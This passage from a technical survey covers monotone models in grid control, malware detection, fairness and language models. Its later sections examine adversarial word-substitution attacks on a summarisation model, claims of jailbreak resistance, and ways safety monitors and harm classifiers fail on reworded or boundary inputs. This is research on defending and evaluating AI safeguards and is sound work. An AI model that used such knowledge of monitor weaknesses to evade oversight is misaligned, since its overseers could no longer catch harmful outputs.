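Let ω* be the deviation at which the grid settles, and let V be the kinetic energy ½ΣM_i(ω_i − ω*)² plus the potential energy in the angles. Then

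V′ = −Σ D_i(ω_i − ω*)² − Σ (ω_i − ω*)(u_i(ω_i) − u_i(ω*)).

If every u_i is increasing, the two factors in the last sum never have opposite signs, so the controllers can only remove energy. Cui and colleagues add a small term to V to prove that the grid settles exponentially fast. The argument works for any values of the inertia, damping and line strengths, so a controller trained on one grid model keeps its guarantee if these values change.

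The model assumes lossless lines, constant voltages and angle differences below 90 degrees between connected buses. The theorem states that the system is stable from every starting state that meets the angle limit, whatever the frequencies, but the proof shows only that V falls while the limit holds. A large frequency difference could push an angle difference past 90 degrees, so the proof covers only starting states with too little energy to exceed the limit.

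For positive ω, each network computes Σ_j q_j ReLU(ω − t_j), with thresholds t_j that rise from zero. Between t_l and the next threshold, the slope is q_1 + … + q_l, so the function is non-decreasing as long as these running totals are non-negative. Individual weights may be negative, which lets the curve flatten out. A ReLU network with only non-negative weights could not do this because it is convex. A mirrored formula handles negative ω, and a final step clips the output to the available power.

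On a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid, the monotone controller's average cost was 11.39% lower than that of the best linear response. These simulations used a more detailed generator model than the proof covers. A network without the monotone structure also reached a low training loss, but it caused large oscillations when it controlled the grid. It was trained on a finite number of two-second trajectories, which evidently did not expose the instability.

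Such controllers stop the frequency from drifting but may leave a constant deviation. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses increasing functions of an accumulated error to return the frequency to its nominal value, again with a stability proof.

### Monotone voltage controllers

*Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (Shi, Qu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar proof for local distribution grids. Controllers adjust the reactive power q, the part of the power flow that mainly supports voltage. For a tree-shaped grid without line losses, the voltages v are approximately Xq plus a term that the controllers cannot influence, where X is a symmetric positive definite matrix. Each controller changes q_i at the rate g_i(v_i), which is zero inside the acceptable voltage range and strictly decreasing outside it.

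The proof uses V = ½gᵀXg, where g lists the rates g_i(v_i). If s_i is the slope of g_i at the current voltage, then

V′ = Σ s_i (v_i′)²,

which is never positive because no slope is positive. Suppose V′ is zero. At buses outside the acceptable range s_i is negative, so v_i′ must be zero, and at buses inside it g_i is zero. Every product g_i v_i′ is then zero. These products add up to gᵀXg, because v′ = Xg, and since X is positive definite, g must be zero. V therefore stops falling only when every voltage is acceptable.

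This guarantees stability, but not safety as barrier certificates define it. The voltages may leave the acceptable range before eventually settling within it. The proof does not use the entries of X, so the grid operator does not need to know the properties of each line. In simulations, Shi and colleagues' controller reduced the control cost of responding to disturbances by more than 30% and the recovery time by a third compared with a linear controller. Standard reinforcement learning often failed to stabilise the voltage.

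If controllers share measurements, each g_i can depend on several voltages, and the condition becomes that the symmetric part of g's Jacobian is negative definite. −g is then monotone in the sense used in optimisation, not in the componentwise order. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) uses communication between buses to replace the separate requirements on individual controllers with a weaker "collective monotone" requirement.

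Real inverters act at intervals, so monotonicity alone does not guarantee stability. With one bus and a time step T, the voltage changes by T·X·g(v) at each step. If g has slope −s, each step multiplies the voltage deviation by 1 − TXs. When s exceeds 2/(TX), the controller overcorrects and the voltage oscillates with growing amplitude.

*Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) derives a limit on the slope that depends on the sampling time. As the sampling time approaches zero, only the monotonicity requirement remains. On single-phase and three-phase test grids, its controllers reduced the cost by 26.7% and the recovery time by 23.6% compared with a linear controller, and each decision took less than a millisecond. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) also limits the slope.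 In its tests, a controller trained without the constraints again made the voltage unstable.

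## Monotone parts in classifiers and language models

Programs and sentences have no natural order, unlike traffic densities, voltages and the intensity of a fire. Before a classifier of programs or text can be monotone, someone must decide which changes count as "higher", and any guarantee depends on that decision.

### Malware detectors that additions cannot fool

A malware detector computes a score from a program's features, such as the library functions it imports and the files it opens, and flags the program if the score passes a threshold. Attackers can often evade detection by adding harmless-looking content without breaking the malicious part.

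*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) uses a monotone score to stop attackers from evading detection by adding features to a file. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, and an attacker can easily change a 0 to a 1 but not a 1 to a 0. From a file with features x, the attacker can only reach points in the box between x and the vector of all ones. A monotone score is lowest in this box at x, so if the detector flags the original file, it also flags every version the attacker can make from it. Proving this takes no extra computation, since the detector already computes the score at x. The threshold is fixed, so the proof also avoids the hard problem of comparing two monotone scores.

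The difficult part is finding suitable features. Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories from an earlier detector, looking for changes that are cheap and do not break the malware. They kept eight categories, some only after changing how they recorded the features:

- **Signatures.** Removing a digital signature is easy, but getting one from a trusted company is hard. The feature is therefore 1 when the signature is missing.
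- **Packers.** These tools hide a program's contents. Switching from one packer to another would lower one feature and raise another, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.
- **Imports.** A program can load the same library in two ways, so both ways share one feature.
- **Counts.** Each power of two has its own feature, which is 1 if the program performs at least that many file operations of a given type.

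They dropped categories such as network addresses, which attackers can change at will.

Incer and colleagues used data on 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014, training boosted decision trees on older scans and testing them on newer ones. The monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier that used all the features detected 74.6% with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The gap of about 13 percentage points in detection reflects both the monotonicity constraint and the dropped features, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

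A combined classifier that flags a file whenever either classifier flags it recovers most of the loss. One such combination detected 73% of malware with about 1% false positives. Its monotone part caught 56% of the malware, and none of the easy changes can make those files evade detection. Attackers may still be able to disguise the other 17%. The combined classifier is not monotone, but it keeps the guarantee for every file that its monotone part flags.

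Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus software in late 2018, and later ran three of them alongside its ordinary classifiers. The monotone models detect less malware overall, but one of them blocked malware that the other models missed on about 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft uses another learned model to combine its classifiers' outputs. Such a combination keeps the guarantee only if a high monotone score is enough by itself to block a file.

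### Changes that the guarantee does not cover

Attackers can sometimes make changes that the designers ruled out. Microsoft describes criminals who got trusted certificates by impersonating registered businesses, and the LockerGoga ransomware was signed with one. Incer and colleagues use a feature that changes from 1 to 0 when a program gains a trusted signature, so the guarantee no longer applies. To limit this risk, they accepted only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates.

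Monotonicity also does not protect against an attacker who removes features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that deletions are often easy for an attacker, and trains classifiers to withstand both insertions and deletions. Monotonicity does not protect against an attacker contaminating the training data either.

The guarantee also covers only files that the detector would have flagged before the attacker changed them. New malware may have different features from the start. Incer and colleagues trained a monotone classifier on data up to March 2013. It detected 57% of malware at that time but 44% in June 2014, while its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

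### Detectors that are robust by design

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) place program P below program P′ if the attacker can transform P into P′. If these transformations never lower a feature and the classifier is monotone in the features, none of them can change a "malicious" verdict to "benign".

They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is monotone in some set of features. This does not help find useful features, because the verdict, written as 1 or 0, is such a feature: in a robust detector it never falls. Their proof assumes that the score never falls, which is more than their definition of robustness requires. Using the verdict instead of the score fixes the proof.

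The experiments compare EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with a set of 40 features chosen because attackers cannot easily lower their values. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one, and the share of 200 detected files that eight automated attacks failed to disguise.

| Model | AUC, chosen features | Resisted | AUC, EMBER | Resisted |
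|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

With EMBER, monotone models resisted fewer attacks than their ordinary counterparts. EMBER's features include proportions, such as how often each byte value occurs in readable strings, and attackers can lower some of them by adding new strings. A score that is monotone in a feature gives no protection if attackers can lower that feature.

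With the chosen features, ordinary models resisted almost every attack and were much more accurate than monotone ones. However, they were tested against only eight attacks, with a minute for each, while the monotone guarantee covers any sequence of allowed transformations.

Gimenez and colleagues also developed ERDALT, which uses examples of attacks to learn combinations of features that attackers do not lower. For instance, replacing one system call with an equivalent one lowers the first call's count but leaves the sum of the two counts unchanged. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER and resisted 96% of the attacks. It offers no guarantee against kinds of attack missing from those examples.

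### A monotone score for sets of features

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduce the cost with a detector called MalSets. It treats an Android app as a set S of text strings, such as the permissions the app requests. An unconstrained network φ turns each string into a vector, and the detector takes the maximum of each coordinate over all the strings:

r_j(S) = max over s in S of φ_j(s).

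The score is a weighted sum of these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding strings cannot lower any maximum, so it cannot lower the score. Only the final weights need a sign constraint, because the order is defined on sets of strings, not on the numbers inside φ.

Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play, with training data from 2021 and test data from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, the detectors received correct labels for 400 apps they were uncertain about. The table gives F1, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

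| Design | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Network with all weights non-negative | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

By adding up to 100 pieces of harmless code, an attacker who knew the model disguised at least 96% of the malware that the unconstrained versions had detected. No attack succeeded against the monotone versions.

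Retraining on attacked apps also helps ordinary detectors. When the monthly data included these apps, the unconstrained version of MalSets reached an F1 of 36.7 or 30.3, depending on how persistent the attacker was. The monotone version stayed at 38.4. Its advantage under attack can therefore be small, and without attacks its F1 is almost ten points lower than the unconstrained version's.

A monotone detector cannot avoid some errors. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, any monotone detector that flags the malicious app must also flag the harmless one. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, this problem affected 32% of the malware. MalSets uses every string, which reduced the share to 3%. Even so, a harmless feature can never make a monotone detector less likely to flag an app.

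### Rules about fair treatment

People can also choose an order on ethical grounds. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) use monotonicity to enforce rules such as "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". They trained an ordinary network to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam. For some admission-test scores, it rated students with lower university grades above otherwise identical students with higher ones. A model constrained to be monotone in both grades and test scores had 94.97% test accuracy, compared with 94.89% for the ordinary network.

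On a credit dataset, making a model monotone in six repayment features reduced test accuracy from 82.0% to 80.9%. Wang and Gupta attribute this to chance, though the gap is rather large to be chance with about 6,000 test examples.

These rules apply only when everything else is equal. A model that never favours a richer school over an otherwise identical poorer one may still favour richer schools on average, because richer and poorer schools also differ in other ways. Wang and Gupta also note that the method does not directly apply to inputs without an order, such as photographs or voice recordings.

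### Monotone layers in a language model

Most language models are transformers, which represent each word or part of a word by a vector called a hidden state. Attention layers combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers then process each hidden state separately. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) makes the feed-forward layers monotone along chosen directions.

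The directions are the rows of a matrix A, and hidden state h is below h′ if Ah ≤ Ah′. Cooper and colleagues propose two ways to choose the directions. The first is to collect pairs of prompts in which one is stronger than the other, train linear classifiers on their hidden states, and use the classifiers' weights as the directions. For example, they rank "Explain this process" below a version that also asks for safety and no actionable steps. The second is to take directions from existing classifiers.

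Each feed-forward layer then computes

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah),

where g is a network with non-negative weights and activations that never decrease. A⁺ is a matrix for which AA⁺ is the identity. The layer reads the position of h along the chosen directions, computes a monotone update, and converts it back into a change in the hidden state. If Ah ≤ Ah′, then g(Ah) ≤ g(Ah′), and so

AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah) ≤ Ah′ + g(Ah′) = AF(h′).

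The layer therefore preserves the order. If Ah ranges over a box, two evaluations give exact bounds on AF(h).

The layer preserves order only along the chosen directions. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, A = (1, −1), A⁺ is the column (0.5, −0.5), and g is ReLU. The layer leaves (0, 0) unchanged and maps (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5). Along the chosen direction, the values 0 and 1 become 0 and 2, which keeps their order. But the second coordinate, which was 0 in both inputs, is now 0 in the first output and −0.5 in the second. A later layer that uses this coordinate could increase or decrease its output as a result.

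Other parts of the transformer can reverse the order even along the chosen directions. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. If that measure is length, (1,1) becomes about (0.71, 0.71) and (1,2) becomes about (0.45, 0.89), so raising the second coordinate lowers the first. Attention computes weighted averages, and a change in one hidden state can shift weight away from another. Cooper and colleagues leave attention unconstrained so that it can handle negation and contradiction.

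The whole model is therefore not monotone, and evaluating it at two corners does not bound its output. The proof also assumes that the hidden states are already ordered. Nothing guarantees that a stricter prompt produces a higher hidden state, so the model has no certificate that adding a safety instruction makes its answer safer.

### The robustness experiment

Cooper and colleagues tested the design on T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, which they trained to summarise news articles. They compared the constrained model with the original T5-small and a version they fine-tuned without the constraint. ROUGE-L measures how much a generated summary overlaps with a reference summary, and loss is higher when the model assigns the reference summary a lower probability. The attack uses the model's gradients to substitute words in the article.

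| Model | ROUGE-L, 200 articles | Attack success, 100 articles | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6 | 69% | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned | 25.0 | 63% | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned with monotone layers | 24.2 | 19% | 0.14 |

The drop from 63% to 19% is too large to be explained by the particular 100 articles used, but the table compares only one trained model of each kind. Repeating the attack with two other random seeds gave identical results, so the seed seems to have had no effect. If so, the repetitions add no evidence.

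An attack counts as successful here if it degrades the model's summary. Cooper and colleagues define success in one place as a fall of more than 10% in ROUGE-L and in another as a rise of more than 10% in loss. The reported numbers fit the second definition. For the fine-tuned model, an average rise of 0.35 and an average degradation of 16.2% imply a starting loss of about 2.2, which matches its validation loss of 2.21. The paper presents the result as evidence of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, but the reported attacks did not try to elicit harmful answers.

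It is also unclear whether monotonicity caused the improvement. The new layers differ from T5's original ones in shape and starting values as well as in the signs of their weights. A fairer comparison would use the same formula, h + A⁺g(Ah), with unconstrained weights in g.

Weaker gradients may explain much of the result. Cooper and colleagues suggest that monotone layers push some neurons into a range where their activation function is nearly flat, which gives the attack less information. This requires an activation function that levels off for large inputs, which ReLU does not. More importantly, harmful word substitutions may still exist even if the attack can no longer find them using gradients. An attack that does not need this model's gradients would be a better test. Cooper and colleagues did try adding fixed phrases to every article, but these raised the loss by less than 1% in all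 three models, too little to distinguish the models.

There appears to be no published replication and no test on a larger model. Cooper and colleagues name larger models and formal guarantees as future work.

### Reward models and safety monitors

Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Some use a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model judges one by one. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the usual reward is a sum, average or weighted sum of the criterion scores. With non-negative weights, this reward is monotone in the scores, so bounds on the scores give bounds on the reward. But the judge is an ordinary language model, and it may give a lower score on some criterion when an answer improves.

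*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats rubric criteria as monotone indicators of a shared quality. A better answer is more likely to meet each criterion, as in a statistical model of exam questions. Training a small model with a reward based on this approach improved its average criterion score by 1.7 points over a standard method. The monotone relationship is a modelling assumption about quality and does not guarantee how the judge will respond to a change in the text.

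*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) studies whether training a model on a preference for answer y over answer z raises y's score relative to z's. Monotonicity here describes the effect of training, whereas in a reward model it would describe how the trained model's output changes with its input.

The problem of choosing an order arises more directly for safety monitors, which flag harmful requests or answers. Adding words can change what a sentence means, whereas adding imports to malware leaves it just as harmful. The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless because of its last two words. A monitor whose score can never fall when words are added would have to score the full question as at least as dangerous as its first five words.

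Ordering requests by how openly they ask for something harmful does not work well either. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that a monitor's score for the same request changes with its wording. A monitor trained on more and less direct versions of requests learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm when every indirect example was harmful. Adding harmless indirect examples reduced false alarms on such text to 1.1%, but false alarms remained a problem for harmless requests containing words like "kill".

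*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) works with a classifier's internal representations, so it doesn't need to order text. It defines harmful regions as boxes of representations and checks whether the classifier flags every point in them. The check relies on the fact that the sigmoid, which turns the classifier's final score into a probability, is increasing. The study tested classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and each failed to flag some points in its harmful regions. The results are exact for representations, but a point in a box may not correspond to any text a user could write.

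A log of actions has a more natural order than text, because later actions do not erase earlier ones. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies this idea to running programs, so each new line in a log can raise the probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. A monitor for AI agents could work the same way, though a long harmless log might then accumulate enough weak evidence to trigger an alarm.

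Nobody appears to have published such a monitor for AI agents, or a reward model with a proof that it is monotone in a meaningful order on text. No published proposal for provably safe AI appears to rely on monotone language-model layers, reward models or monitors.
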